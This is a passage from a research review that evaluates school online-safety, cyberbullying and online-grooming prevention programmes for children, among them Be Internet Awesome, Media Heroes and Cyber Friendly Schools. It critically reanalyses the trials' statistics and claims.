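Be Internet Awesome is a free online-safety course for children aged 8 to 12 that Google launched in 2017. By June 2021 it had spread to 30 countries and 16 languages, according to THE Journal's *Google Launches SEL Lessons, Educator Resources* (2021). The ThinkUKnow researchers compared pupils only on the day of the talk, but researchers testing Be Internet Awesome surveyed pupils again at least six weeks after the lessons. They asked what pupils had done online as well as what they knew.

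### Five lessons and four games

Google developed the course with online-safety organisations, including the Family Online Safety Institute and ConnectSafely, according to Google's launch announcement, *Be Internet Awesome*. Teachers need no special training. Four of the five lessons come with an online game set in an imaginary world, Interland. The activities in the table come from an Australian edition, Google's *Be Internet Awesome curriculum*. The last column gives the predicted result that each lesson most directly aims at. The evaluators also expected pupils to gain knowledge and confidence.

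| Lesson | Game | One activity | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Care | Mindful Mountain | Guess what a teenager is like from their posts | More thought about privacy before posting |
| Don't Fall for Fake | Reality River | Learn how phishing (fraudulent messages that steal information) works | Recognising a safe website |
| Secure Your Secrets | Tower of Treasure | Build a strong password | Checking privacy settings; not sharing passwords |
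| It's Cool to Be Kind | Kind Kingdom | Plan how to help someone who is being bullied | Less harassment and more civility |
| When in Doubt, Talk It Out | None | Decide which problems need an adult | Asking parents for help |

Some activities give pupils practice in judgement. In the first lesson, they read posts by three invented teenagers, describe each teenager, and then learn how wrong their guesses were. They then reread the posts as a parent, employer or police officer might, and cross out whatever the teenager would not want that person to see. Other parts teach vocabulary, such as "digital footprint", meaning all the information about a person online.

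The evaluators did not test two of the most practical skills in the course, spotting a phishing message and making a strong password.

### From eighteen schools to fourteen

Google commissioned the evaluation from the Crimes against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire, according to Google's *Helping kids be safe, confident online explorers*. The researchers contacted about 5,000 schools. Nineteen responded, and one soon dropped out. The researchers paired the other 18 by grade level, ethnic mix and the share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, then randomly chose one school in each pair to teach the course in 2018–19. This makes the study a cluster randomised trial. The control schools agreed not to use the course until after the final survey.

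Two schools withdrew before the school year began because of staff changes. The researchers dropped two more from the analysis because of errors in pupils' identification numbers and other tracking problems. That left seven schools that taught the lessons and seven control schools, in nine states.

Librarians, technology specialists or class teachers gave the lessons between October and February, usually about once a week. The study required all five lessons, but 13% of instructors ran out of time to finish them. Pupils in grades 4 to 6 (aged roughly 9 to 12) answered one survey before the lessons and another 6 to 12 weeks after them. The researchers could match a second survey to 1,072 of the 1,536 pupils who took the first.

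### The words stuck

The researchers tested 16 outcomes, 15 of which are in the table. One school that taught the lessons was much larger than the rest, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. An odds ratio above 1 means the answer was more common, or stronger, among pupils who had the lessons.

| Outcome | All 14 schools | Without the largest school (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows "catfishing" (posing as someone else online) | 1.99 (p < 0.001) | 2.25 (1.36 to 3.73) |
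| Knows "digital footprint" | 2.09 (p = 0.006) | 2.36 (1.48 to 3.76) |
| Knows the signs of a safe website | 2.07 (p = 0.028) | 2.02 (0.96 to 4.27) |
| Knows "hacker" | No clear difference | 1.07 (0.44 to 2.58) |
| Knows "trolling" | No clear difference | 1.09 (0.74 to 1.59) |
| Feels able to handle someone being mean online | 1.34 (p = 0.047) | 1.29 (0.92 to 1.83) |
| Feels able to handle something upsetting online | 1.54 (p = 0.031) | 1.54 (0.97 to 2.46) |
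| Checks privacy settings on new accounts | No clear difference | 1.13 (0.76 to 1.68) |
| Keeps social media posts private | No clear difference | 0.68 (0.39 to 1.20) |
| Thinks of others' privacy before posting pictures | No clear difference | 0.72 (0.44 to 1.17) |
| Thinks about who might see a post | No clear difference | 0.84 (0.52 to 1.36) |
| Sees sharing passwords with friends as risky | No clear difference | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) |
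| Asked a parent for help with a hard problem online | No clear difference | 0.97 (0.66 to 1.44) |
| Asked a parent what to say back to someone online | No clear difference | 0.91 (0.54 to 1.53) |
| Harassed someone online in the past month | 1.96 (p = 0.078) | 2.39 (1.25 to 4.57) |

An odds ratio of 2 is a substantial gain in knowledge. If half the control pupils knew what "digital footprint" meant, two-thirds of the taught pupils would know. This converts to an effect size of about 0.4, similar to the gains on i-SAFE's factual questions. It is a little more impressive than the ThinkUKnow result, because these pupils had at least six weeks to forget what they had learned.

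The "digital footprint" result is the most convincing, partly because the researchers reported no lead for the taught pupils on that term before the lessons. On "catfishing", taught pupils were already ahead by an effect size of 0.37, about as much as the lessons later seemed to add. The researchers adjusted for earlier answers, but one multiple-choice question is a crude measure of what a child knows, so the adjustment may not have removed all of that lead. The gains on both terms remained statistically significant when the researchers left out the largest school and, separately, when they left out the fourth-graders. The gain on safe websites was no longer significant in either case.

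The confidence gains are small, with effect sizes of about 0.16 and 0.24. Ecorys' *Research findings! How does Google help people with their media literacy* (2024), a summary of another evaluation that Google commissioned, reports that 88% of pupils who took the course felt more capable of protecting themselves online. But as with Childnet's survey, that figure depends on pupils judging their own improvement. Ecorys recommended more follow-up to find out whether confidence lasts. The New Hampshire trial suggests that a small gain lasts for two or three months, but the researchers did not test whether the more confident pupils knew what to do.

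### Privacy, parents and politeness

None of the behaviour measures clearly improved. The 16th outcome was a civility scale from 8 to 32, based on how well pupils said eight statements described them, including one about trying not to sound mean. Pupils who were taught the lessons scored 0.72 points higher after adjustment, with a 95% range of about −0.3 to 1.8.

The privacy results are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because many of the children were too young to have the habits the trial measured. Only 53% used social media, and about a third did not post or share anything online. The researchers excluded pupils from privacy questions that did not apply to them, which left 487 in one analysis. When the largest school is excluded, the range for checking privacy settings extends to 1.68. The lessons could therefore have improved this habit more than they improved confidence without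 the trial detecting it.

But unlike the estimates in the Missing evaluation, these don't suggest an undetected benefit. Estimates for three of the four privacy habits slightly favored the untaught group, both when the analysis excluded the largest school and when it excluded the fourth-graders.

Privacy habits can be taught. *A systematic review of school‐based interventions to promote digital resilience in children* describes a study in which taught pupils were more likely than a control group to report changing their online profiles, for example by altering privacy settings. It also describes another study in which taught pupils revealed less about their identity on social networks.

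The questions about parents have a different flaw. Pupils reported whether they had asked for help in the past month, and more than half had not. A child who had no trouble online had nothing to ask about, so a course that prevented trouble could have reduced requests for help. It would have been better to ask only pupils who had run into a problem. Even so, the result matches that of the ThinkUKnow trial, in which pupils became no more willing to tell adults other than the police. The New Hampshire researchers suspect that most children who keep quiet already know they could tell an adult. They cite research showing that young people doubted telling would help, and suggest that pupils rehearse the conversation.

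### Did the lessons make pupils nastier?

Pupils counted as harassers if they said that in the past month they had made rude comments about someone online, spread rumours, or posted a picture or video they knew might upset someone. The odds of being a harasser were nearly twice as high in the taught schools. The p value of 0.078 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.1 for the odds ratio. If 10% of control pupils had harassed someone, the share of taught pupils who had done so could be from 9% to nearly a third.

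Leaving out the largest school makes the result look worse, with the odds ratio rising to 2.39 and becoming statistically significant (p = 0.009). Without the fourth-graders, the odds ratio is 2.20, with a range of 0.85 to 5.70. The researchers still described their findings as "mostly consistent" across the repeated analyses.

This is poor evidence that the lessons caused harassment. With 16 outcomes, a Bonferroni correction would require a p value below about 0.003, and the result misses that threshold even when the largest school is excluded. The lesson on kindness may have taught pupils to recognise their own remarks as rude, so that they reported more harassment without committing more. Pupils who received the lessons were also more likely from the start to own a phone, use social media and post online. The researchers adjusted for grade and earlier behaviour but not for phone ownership,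 and a child with a phone has more chances to be unpleasant during the year. With only seven schools in each group, one or two vicious group chats could also have affected the result.

Concluding that the lessons were harmless would be just as wrong. The range includes a serious increase, and readers would be less likely to dismiss a p value of 0.009 if it favoured the course. A new trial could ask pupils how classmates had treated them, so that the results would not depend on harassers recognising or admitting what they did. The New Hampshire researchers suggested that schools wanting to reduce cyberbullying might do better with established whole-school bullying prevention.

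### How much the other flaws matter

The trial began with few schools, and two from each group left for administrative reasons, so there is no sign that they left because the lessons were going badly. After that, pupils in the taught schools were 64% white on average, compared with 40% in the control schools. The control group also had proportionally more fourth-graders, which probably explains much of the gap in phone ownership and posting. These differences mean the results depend heavily on statistical adjustment.

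Two control schools had to teach digital literacy that year and used material their own educators had written, while some of the schools teaching Google's lessons did not finish them. Both problems would have narrowed the gap between the groups. But neither easily explains why behaviour did not change, because both would also have hidden gains in knowledge, and knowledge still rose.

The participating schools were also unusual, since only one was urban and they were about half the size of the average American school. Fewer than one in 250 of the schools contacted took part. The researchers called for repeat studies of this course and others. The Crimes against Children Research Center lists a 2023 project to evaluate a digital citizenship course from Common Sense Education.

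### What Google told the public

Google announced the results in June 2021, while the paper was still under peer review. Google said pupils better understood "being civil online", which websites are safe, and how to respond to cyberbullying more confidently. The paper, published in 2023, supports the claims about websites and cyberbullying but reports no significant effect on civility. Google may have been relying on an earlier analysis.

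Its Australian curriculum calls the course the first internet safety programme "proven to positively impact student learning". "Learning" fairly describes what the trial found, but the claim to be first is harder to defend given the earlier i-SAFE results. The i-SAFE evaluation did not, however, use random assignment.

### The British sister programmes

Google also supported two British programmes. Be Internet Legends, for ages 7 to 11, covers nearly the same five themes and uses the Interland games. Be Internet Citizens, for ages 13 to 15, covers false news, emotional manipulation, "us versus them" arguments and hate speech. *Be Internet Legends and Be Internet Citizens* (Phillips, Gatewood and Parker, 2020) evaluates both programmes. The evaluation was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that had revised the teenagers' lessons.

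They make bolder headline claims than the New Hampshire researchers, based on a weaker design. For Legends, they surveyed pupils at four primary schools before and immediately after the programme. Some pupils had lessons, some an assembly, some both, and a comparison group had neither. The methods chapter does not mention random assignment, and the main tables show before-and-after scores only for the pupils who took part.

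The most prominent result is that 83% of the children who completed Legends said straight after the programme that they would behave differently online. The American researchers tested much the same material, asked about behaviour weeks later and found no clear improvement, so these stated intentions are a poor guide to what the British children went on to do.

The report also lists a 92% increase in older primary pupils' confidence about building a good digital footprint. This is the increase in their average rating, from 2.72 to 5.21 on a seven-point scale, not a share of pupils. After the lessons, 65% felt confident about building a good digital footprint, but only 29% could correctly describe what one was, so at least a third of the pupils were confident about something they could not explain.

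Still, 29% was a large improvement on the 5% who could describe it beforehand, which supports the American finding that this term can be taught. Younger pupils also learned about passwords. Among those who had both lessons and an assembly, the share who could describe a strong password rose from 47% to 81%.

Phillips and colleagues also reported disappointing results. Older primary pupils became no more confident about when to talk to an adult, though they had started at 6.25 out of 7. Among younger pupils who had the lessons, agreement with "I think about how to keep my posts private" fell by 12%. The researchers suggest that these children had overrated themselves before they understood the risks. That may be right, but if lessons can change how children rate themselves, the increases are suspect too.

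Be Internet Citizens had longer follow-ups, of three months for teenagers taught by specially trained teachers and youth workers and up to six months for those who attended one-day workshops. Phillips and colleagues write in their summary that 71% of teenagers could identify fake news three months after the programme, up from 42%, but the results tables give those figures for workshop pupils after six months. At three months, the share had risen from 24% to 26% among workshop pupils and from 35% to 39% among those taught by trained staff, and neither change was statistically significant. Teenagers taught by trained staff kept their gains on hate speech and scapegoating, but the tables do not support the claim that they also retained what they had learned about fake news.

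### From online safety to AI

Google has changed the American course considerably since the trial. In 2021, partly in response to the evaluation, it added 11 lessons, including some on harassment and bullying. It has since added lessons on AI literacy.

Google's *Understanding AI* (2025) contains three AI lessons for grades 2 to 8. The first two take about 45 minutes each. Pupils learn terms such as "prompt" and "generative AI", compare an AI system to a baker who has noticed patterns in recipes, and sort ten examples by the task AI is doing. Most of the stated goals are for pupils to define, describe, explain or recognise something, and the 2018–19 trial of the earlier lessons suggests that lessons like these can achieve some goals of this kind. The AI lessons also tell pupils to keep personal details private and to ask a trusted adult when unsure. The earlier lessons gave similar advice,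 and the trial found no clear change in whether pupils followed it.

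## Cyberbullying programmes

Cyberbullying means repeatedly sending or posting hostile messages by phone or computer to hurt or upset someone. It is the online harm that school programmes have most clearly reduced, although the average reduction is small. Programmes that target cyberbullying have done better than general safety courses. i-SAFE taught pupils facts without clearly changing their behaviour, and harassment may even have increased in the Be Internet Awesome trial. Evaluators of cyberbullying programmes usually measure the top two rungs of the outcome ladder, behaviour and exposure to harm, by asking pupils how often they have bullied others online and how often others have bullied them.

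### What 44 randomised trials found

*School-Based Intervention on Cyberbullying-Related Outcomes* (Shi, Lau and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with 65,707 participants in 15 countries. A meta-analysis averages the trials' results on a common scale, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The effect size was −0.15 for bullying others and −0.11 for being bullied, where a negative number means less bullying. An effect of −0.15 means that the average pupil who was taught the programme bullied others less than about 56% of the control group did.

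Knowledge improved by 0.15, while attitudes, awareness, bystanders' involvement and general well-being showed no meaningful change. This pattern is odd because if lessons worked by informing pupils, knowledge should improve much more than behaviour, as it did with i-SAFE. The pattern may arise partly because different trials measured different outcomes. The programmes may also change what pupils think their classmates will tolerate, which a knowledge test would not measure.

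Shi and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low to very low, so better trials could change the estimates considerably. Three other reviews also found reductions in cyberbullying. *Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?* (Gaffney, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) covered 26 evaluations published up to 2017. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) also included general violence-prevention programmes whose evaluators had measured cyberbullying. *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* (2025) combined 30 studies and reported much larger effects.

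| Review | Evidence | Bullying others | Being bullied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 44 randomised trials | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Polanin and colleagues | 44 studies of bullying others, 39 of being bullied | −0.19 (−0.28 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* | 30 studies | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Gaffney and colleagues | 26 evaluations | About 10–15% less | About 14% less |

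*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The smaller estimates are more trustworthy. Shi and colleagues excluded quasi-experiments, which produced larger effects than randomised trials in *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents*. Gaffney and colleagues found larger effects in randomised trials, so weaker designs don't always inflate the estimates. But the reviews with the most studies all found effects between 0.1 and 0.2.

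An average of that size is a poor guide to any one programme. Polanin and colleagues estimated that the true effects on bullying others have a standard deviation across studies of about a quarter of a point on the same scale. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one programme in five has no effect or increases bullying. Among the programmes they compared by name, i-SAFE had the smallest effect on bullying others. The 14 American studies averaged −0.11, with a range from −0.33 to 0.10, so most of the evidence that these programmes work comes from trials in other countries.

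Polanin and colleagues' figures don't show that programmes designed specifically for cyberbullying reduce it more than general anti-bullying programmes do. The effect on bullying others was −0.20 for specific programmes and −0.15 for general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The researchers concluded that schools need specific programmes because general ones did not reduce cyberbullying, but the effect of general programmes missed statistical significance mainly because there were only nine studies of them.

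### Media Heroes: ten weeks or one day

Media Heroes (*Medienhelden* in German) is a programme for grades 7 to 10. Ordinary teachers run it after eight hours of training. The long version has one 90-minute session a week for about ten weeks.

Pupils start with the benefits and dangers of new media, then discuss what counts as cyberbullying and how it affects people. They practise seeing an incident from different points of view and act out the roles in it. More experienced pupils teach the others how to protect themselves online. The class then holds a mock trial to learn how the law treats cyberbullying. Near the end, pupils run an evening for their parents, and in the last sessions they review what they have learned.

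The programme's design follows the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model in which people's attitudes, the norms around them and their sense of control shape what they intend to do, and their intentions shape what they do. The programme teaches facts, but it also spends much of its time on practice.

The short version takes one day and has four 90-minute sessions. It leaves out the law and has fewer exercises on the other topics. It still lasts six hours, almost twice as long as the five i-SAFE lessons combined.

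Two papers report the same 2011 trial in a large German city: *Prevention 2.0* (Wölfer, Schultze-Krumbholz and colleagues) and *Prävention von Cybermobbing und Reduzierung aggressiven Verhaltens Jugendlicher durch das Programm Medienhelden* (Schultze-Krumbholz, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2014). Five schools took part, four of them *Gymnasien*, the academic type of German secondary school. Heads or department heads randomly assigned classes to receive the programme or wait a year for it. Pupils completed surveys in January, before the lessons, and in November or December, about six months after the lessons ended.

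The survey listed 11 kinds of cyberbullying, such as insulting someone by text or online message. Pupils marked how often they had done each one, from 0 (never) to 4 (more than once a week), and each pupil's score was the average of their answers. The first two columns of scores come from Schultze-Krumbholz and colleagues. The last column comes from Wölfer and colleagues, who accounted for pupils being grouped in classes and adjusted for age, sex and earlier aggression, among other things.

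| Group | Pupils | Before | Six months after | Effect against control, in standard deviations (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long version | 191 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.38 (−0.60 to −0.16) |
| Short version | 97 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.27 (−0.56 to 0.02) |
| No programme | 302 | 0.07 | 0.15 | |

*The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The two papers' samples differ by a few pupils.*

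The evidence is stronger for the long version. Cyberbullying fell in the classes that had it, and so did pupils' stated willingness to cyberbully in three imagined situations, such as after receiving an insulting message. Neither fell significantly after the short version by the usual two-tailed test, though the effect on cyberbullying came close. Wölfer and colleagues counted that effect as significant because they used a one-tailed test, which checks for benefit but not harm.

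That does not show that the ten-week version works better than the one-day version. Their effects did not differ significantly, and 35 classes are too few to detect a moderate difference. Schools also chose which version to teach, and those willing to give up ten weeks of ethics lessons may have had keener teachers or a head who took bullying more seriously, either of which could have improved the results. Shi and colleagues found larger effects in programmes of at least five hours, but both versions of Media Heroes are longer than that.

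### The pupils who had no programme

More than half of the long version's advantage comes from the control group, whose average score doubled. Wölfer and colleagues interpret this as what happens when schools leave children to deal with the problem alone, but the deterioration seems less widespread than that implies. The share of control pupils who cyberbullied someone repeatedly barely changed, from 10% to 11%. Girls' average score did not change, while boys' rose from 0.11 to 0.24 and their answers varied far more than before.

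A few extreme answers could produce this pattern. If five of the roughly 300 pupils chose the highest answer to every item, they would account for nearly the whole increase. Such answers might reflect severe bullying or pupils not taking the survey seriously. Cyberbullying scores were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.16 between the first and second surveys, compared with 0.61 for aggression such as hitting back when provoked.

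Extreme answers explain less of the fall in the long-version classes. A single pupil with the highest possible score at the first survey would produce the spread of answers the researchers reported, but only about a third of the fall. The control group also worsened in the Spanish trial reported in *Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying*, where pupils with no programme reported being bullied online more over time, while taught pupils reported it less. Media Heroes probably reduced cyberbullying, but by an uncertain amount. The share of taught pupils who bullied repeatedly would have been a more robust measure than the average score, but Wölfer and colleagues published that share only for the control group.

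Media Heroes has not clearly protected victims. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2016 analysis of the programme that found less cyberbullying by taught pupils in at least one comparison, but no significant reduction in being cyberbullied. If taught pupils did bully less, those who benefited may have been in other classes or schools, where the survey would not have counted them as taught. Alternatively, some taught pupils may have continued bullying but stopped admitting it.

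### Cyber Friendly Schools: a good first year

Cyber Friendly Schools, a programme from Western Australia, tried to change whole schools. It had three parts, one for staff and the wider school community, one for pupils and one for parents, each with teaching materials, a website and training (*Cyber-friendly schools*, 2018). Schools also recruited 14- and 15-year-old pupils as "cyber leaders", who helped to start the school's activities (*Postscript*, 2018).

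Cross and colleagues (2016), in *Longitudinal impact of the cyber friendly schools program on adolescents' cyberbullying behavior*, tested the programme in 35 private secondary schools in Perth with more than 3,000 pupils. They randomly assigned 19 schools to the programme and 16 to continue as usual. Assigning whole schools avoids a weakness of the Media Heroes trial, in which taught and untaught classes shared a playground. Pupils were in grade 8, aged about 13, when they answered the first survey in 2010, and they answered again in 2011 and 2012.

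Between the first two surveys, the odds of bullying others online and of being bullied fell more in the schools with the programme. This is a better result than that of Media Heroes because it includes victims. But Cross and colleagues found no other differences between the groups, so there is no evidence of any further effect by 2012.

Teachers delivered only about a third of the programme's content, which makes the trial hard to interpret. Full delivery might have produced a larger or longer-lasting benefit. But the third that teachers chose to deliver may have been the useful part, or the cyber leaders may have mattered more than the lessons. The trial does measure the effect of giving busy schools a large programme and some training, which is what a government would get if it did the same.

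Friendly Schools, the organisation behind the programme, presents the trial as the world's first randomised controlled trial to show a reduction in cyberbullying. It accurately reports that victimisation fell "through Year 9" but leaves out what happened afterwards. The claim to be first is doubtful, because KiVa, a Finnish whole-school anti-bullying programme, had already reduced cyberbullying victimisation in a randomised trial published in 2013. The reviews by Polanin and colleagues and by Bezerra and colleagues both include the KiVa trial.

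### One fewer victim for every 48 pupils

An effect size of −0.11 is hard for a head teacher to use when deciding whether to give up lesson time. If 15% of pupils would be victims of cyberbullying without a programme, and the programme cuts this by Gaffney and colleagues' estimate of 14%, the share of victims falls by 2.1 percentage points to 12.9%. The school would therefore have to teach about 48 pupils to have one fewer victim. In a year group of 240, there would be 31 victims instead of 36.

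Teaching two classes of 24 to spare one child from bullying is a modest commitment if the programme takes a day. The long version of Media Heroes takes 15 hours per class, or 30 hours of lessons for both, and a school might reasonably ask what else it could do with that time.

The number of pupils a school must teach to prevent one from being a victim depends heavily on how common cyberbullying is. Schultze-Krumbholz and colleagues cite German surveys in which between 4% and 19% of pupils had been victims at least two or three times a month. A 14% cut would mean one fewer victim for every 38 pupils taught if the rate were 19%, and one for every 179 if it were 4%. Both figures assume that the programme achieves the same 14% cut everywhere, though lessons may prevent a smaller share of bullying in schools that have little of it.

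The size of the reduction is uncertain too. Polanin and colleagues' estimate of −0.13 for being bullied corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.79 (by the standard conversion, which multiplies the effect size by 1.81 and takes the exponential). That would reduce the share of pupils who are bullied from 15% to 12.2%, or one fewer victim for every 36 pupils. Across their 95% range, it could be one fewer for every 24 pupils or one fewer for about every 90.

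The example rests on two further assumptions. It treats the 14% as a reduction in the number of victims, but some trials measure how often pupils are bullied, and a programme could halve the number of insults without reducing the number of people insulted. It also defines a victim as someone who reports bullying within the survey's time window, such as the past two months or the past term. The same lessons would protect more pupils than the calculation suggests if the benefit lasted for years, but would protect those pupils only for a while if it disappeared by the summer.

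### Can pupils' answers be trusted?

Both Media Heroes papers rely entirely on what pupils said about themselves. Wölfer and colleagues argue there is little alternative, because cyberbullying is often anonymous and teachers rarely see it. Schultze-Krumbholz and colleagues say asking classmates would not help much, since only close friends know what a pupil does online.

The resulting error probably makes programmes look better at reducing bullying and worse at protecting victims than they are, because lessons can teach bullies to hide what they did and victims to recognise what happened to them. If lessons changed only pupils' answers, reports of bullying others should fall while reports of being bullied stay level or rise. The Media Heroes results came close to this pattern. Across the reviews, however, both measures fell, which is the best reason to believe that some of the improvement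 is real.

In the three reviews that give effect sizes, the effect on bullying others is still somewhat larger than the effect on being bullied. This difference would be expected if some pupils had learned from the programmes not to admit bullying others. The calculation above therefore uses the effect on being bullied, which is the safer estimate.

### Later surveys and missing studies

There is little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. The trials that Shi and colleagues combined followed pupils for no more than six months. In Polanin and colleagues' review, the effect on bullying others was −0.18 both straight after the programmes and at later surveys. The effect on being bullied was −0.14 straight after and −0.11 later. The benefit therefore seems to have mostly lasted, but only eight studies had a later survey, and researchers may be more willing to pay for one when the first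 results are encouraging. The disappointing results in the final year of Cyber Friendly Schools are another reason for caution, since few other trials followed pupils for that long.

Missing studies are a more serious worry. Journals and researchers tend to publish successes, which makes the average published result too favourable. Polanin and colleagues suspected that many evaluators of general anti-bullying programmes had asked about cyberbullying but never reported the answers, so they emailed 600 researchers to ask. Only 75 replied, yielding three more studies. Some of the other 525 probably had nothing to report, but nobody knows how many had measured cyberbullying and found no improvement.

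The review included unpublished work, such as student dissertations. The list of studies at the end of the report marks 12 of the 50 as unpublished, but a summary table in the same report shows 38 because its "published" and "unpublished" labels are swapped. Including unpublished studies makes the average more believable, but it can't correct for studies that no one could find.

Many evaluators, including the developers of Media Heroes, test programmes they designed themselves. They know how the programme should work and train its teachers well, so results may be worse when a school runs it using only the manual.

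### When the bullies are in the classroom

Anti-bullying programmes have an advantage over lessons about predators or scams because the people who cause the harm are often in the classroom. Wölfer and colleagues note that online bullies and their victims often know each other from school. A lesson on cyberbullying can therefore persuade bullies to stop, or their friends not to laugh, as well as helping possible victims. A lesson about predators can reach only the possible victims, who must later recognise a skilled adult's tricks, perhaps after months and alone, and the predator can change tactics.

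Cyberbullying programmes can reduce harm a little without improving pupils' knowledge much. This may be because when a bully stops, the harm stops for everyone they were bullying, including classmates who learned nothing from the lesson.

In the Media Heroes trial, cyberbullying fell more in classes whose pupils were, on average, better at seeing things from other people's points of view. A pupil's own score on this skill made no clear difference. Wölfer and colleagues suggest that such classes boost the programme's effect, but their analysis did not test whether the programme worked better there, and the same association could hold in classes that did not take the programme.

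*Effects of an incremental theory of personality intervention on the reciprocity* reports a Spanish trial of lessons on people's capacity to change. Pupils in classes with more victims were more likely to be victims themselves, and pupils who were bullied more also bullied others more. The lessons weakened the link between being bullied and bullying others, but they did not reduce victimisation. If victims often retaliate, stopping one pupil from bullying may prevent several later incidents, and a programme that starts early could do more good than one that starts only after a crisis.

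Many programmes try to enlist bystanders. Monash University's *From passive observers to active supporters* explains that this moves some responsibility from the individuals involved to the people around them. For face-to-face bullying, Bezerra and colleagues found that programmes with a bystander component cut the share of pupils who bullied by 25% (95% range 5% to 40%) and the share who were bullied by 37% (1% to 60%). They rated both results as high-certainty, which is generous for the second because its range only just excludes no effect.

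Bezerra and colleagues found no clear benefit from cyberbullying programmes. Their best estimate, from only two studies, is that 7% fewer pupils bullied others online, with a range from 39% fewer to 40% more. They rightly call this inconclusive rather than a failure. Onlookers also did not clearly become more likely to defend a victim or fetch an adult.

Bezerra and colleagues suspect that bystander programmes work more by removing the audience's approval than by getting pupils to defend the victim. A pupil who gets no laughs for an insult has less reason to repeat it. This fits the results for face-to-face bullying, although the review did not test the explanation. Disapproval may work less well online, because someone posting from an anonymous account can't see the audience's faces as a playground bully can, and may never find out that half the class disapproved. The post can also go on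 hurting its target long after everyone else who saw it has lost interest.

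## Online grooming: a 40-minute lesson tested over six months

According to the World Health Organization's 2022 review *What works to prevent online violence against children?*, evidence on whether prevention programmes work is available for cyberbullying but "is not yet available" for online sexual exploitation. WHO also thought a single talk or film was unlikely to work.

In *A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents*, the Spanish researchers Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix (2022) report a randomised trial of a single lesson for pupils aged 11 to 17. Three and six months after the lesson, they asked the pupils about their contact with adults online.

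### Two lessons in one classroom

The trial began in autumn 2020 with 856 pupils at five schools in Bizkaia, in the Basque Country. Pupils worked alone on classroom computers for about 40 minutes, so the researchers could randomly assign individual pupils instead of whole classes. They gave 397 pupils the grooming lesson and 459 a lesson of the same length on coping with online aggression from other pupils. The second lesson served as an active control, but classmates in different groups could tell each other what they had learned.

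In the first of the grooming lesson's three parts, pupils watched films and read real cases and information about grooming and sexting (sending sexual messages or images). One film showed a 14-year-old girl whose online boyfriend turned out to be a man in his thirties. Pupils then wrote down the risks. Finally, they considered what they would do if an adult approached them sexually, and received advice on preventing and handling such approaches. The lesson also included accounts by teenagers their age. Pupils then wrote what they would say to someone like them to stop the same thing happening.

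At each survey, pupils answered five questions about how often adults had solicited them, for example by asking for sex over a webcam. They answered five more about sexualised interaction, which ranged from talking about sex with an adult online to more serious contact. A pupil who replies to a groomer is still the victim, but a lesson might prevent the reply, which is a step towards further abuse. The ThinkUKnow trial, by contrast, measured only what pupils said they would do.

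Before the lesson, 21% of girls and 8% of boys reported solicitation by an adult. About 7% of all pupils reported sexualised interaction.

### What the lesson changed

The main result is that solicitation was less strongly linked to interaction among pupils who took the grooming lesson. In the control group, each point of reported solicitation above a pupil's usual level went with 0.23 extra points of reported interaction, on a scale that reduces the influence of extreme answers. Among pupils who took the lesson, the figure was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the groups was −0.16 (p = 0.015), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.29 to −0.03, so the lesson could have removed the link completely or barely weakened it.

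Calvete and colleagues concluded that the lesson protected pupils when adults solicited them, but did not show that it stopped adults from soliciting. The article gives solicitation rates for boys and girls but not for the lesson and comparison groups, and a lesson for pupils has little influence over who messages them first.

The results did not show a fall in sexualised interaction overall, either. It changed by about the same amount over time in both groups (p = 0.816), and the model's general term for receiving the grooming lesson was also close to zero (−0.01, p = 0.275). The researchers concluded from this that the benefit came entirely from how pupils responded to solicitation. But if taught pupils responded less and adults solicited them as often as before, their total interaction should have fallen too. It may have fallen by too little for the trial to detect, since only about 50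 pupils across both groups reported any interaction at each follow-up.

The link could also have weakened because taught pupils became better at recognising solicitation and so reported more of it, even if their behaviour did not change. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the survey asked about fairly specific requests. The calculation also pools all three surveys, including the one before the lesson, so it tests whether the link differed between the groups but not directly whether the difference appeared only after the lesson.

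### The control group's lesson came first

The researchers originally registered the trial to test whether the lesson on online aggression helped victims cope, with the grooming lesson as the control. Calvete, Orue and colleagues (2022) reported that test in *A growth mindset intervention to promote resilience against online peer victimization*. The grooming article, which is labelled a secondary analysis, reverses the two lessons' roles.

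This makes the p value of 0.015 weaker evidence. Researchers who register an outcome and a method in advance can't later choose whichever analysis looks best. Nothing suggests that this team chose its analysis that way, but a reader can't rule it out as confidently as for the registered outcomes. The result needs to be replicated in a trial designed to test it.

Absences are a smaller worry because about 10% of pupils missed each follow-up, mostly through illness, and the two groups lost similar shares. However, the absent pupils had reported more sexting, so the surveys may have missed some of those at greatest risk. In the registered study, adjusting for sexting barely changed the results, but those results were not about grooming.

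The schools may not be typical. The researchers invited 20 schools, but eight declined and seven did not reply. Almost 40% of parents worked in scientific or intellectual professions, about twice the share among workers nationally.

### Knowledge rose, then fell back

The lesson's effect on knowledge is much clearer, at least for the first three months. Its design followed that of an earlier lesson, which Gámez-Guadix, Román and colleagues (2021) tested only for its effect on knowledge in *Creencias erróneas sobre el abuso sexual online de menores*. In that study, pupils who took the lesson did better than a control group on eight of 11 questions about grooming.

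In the 2022 trial, pupils answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to ten statements, such as "Boys can also be victims of online child sexual abuse". "Don't know" earned no points. The scores below come from the curves that Calvete and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Before | Straight after | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming lesson | 6.12 | 6.83 | 6.88 | 6.27 |
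| Control lesson | 5.83 | 5.20 | 5.13 | 5.62 |
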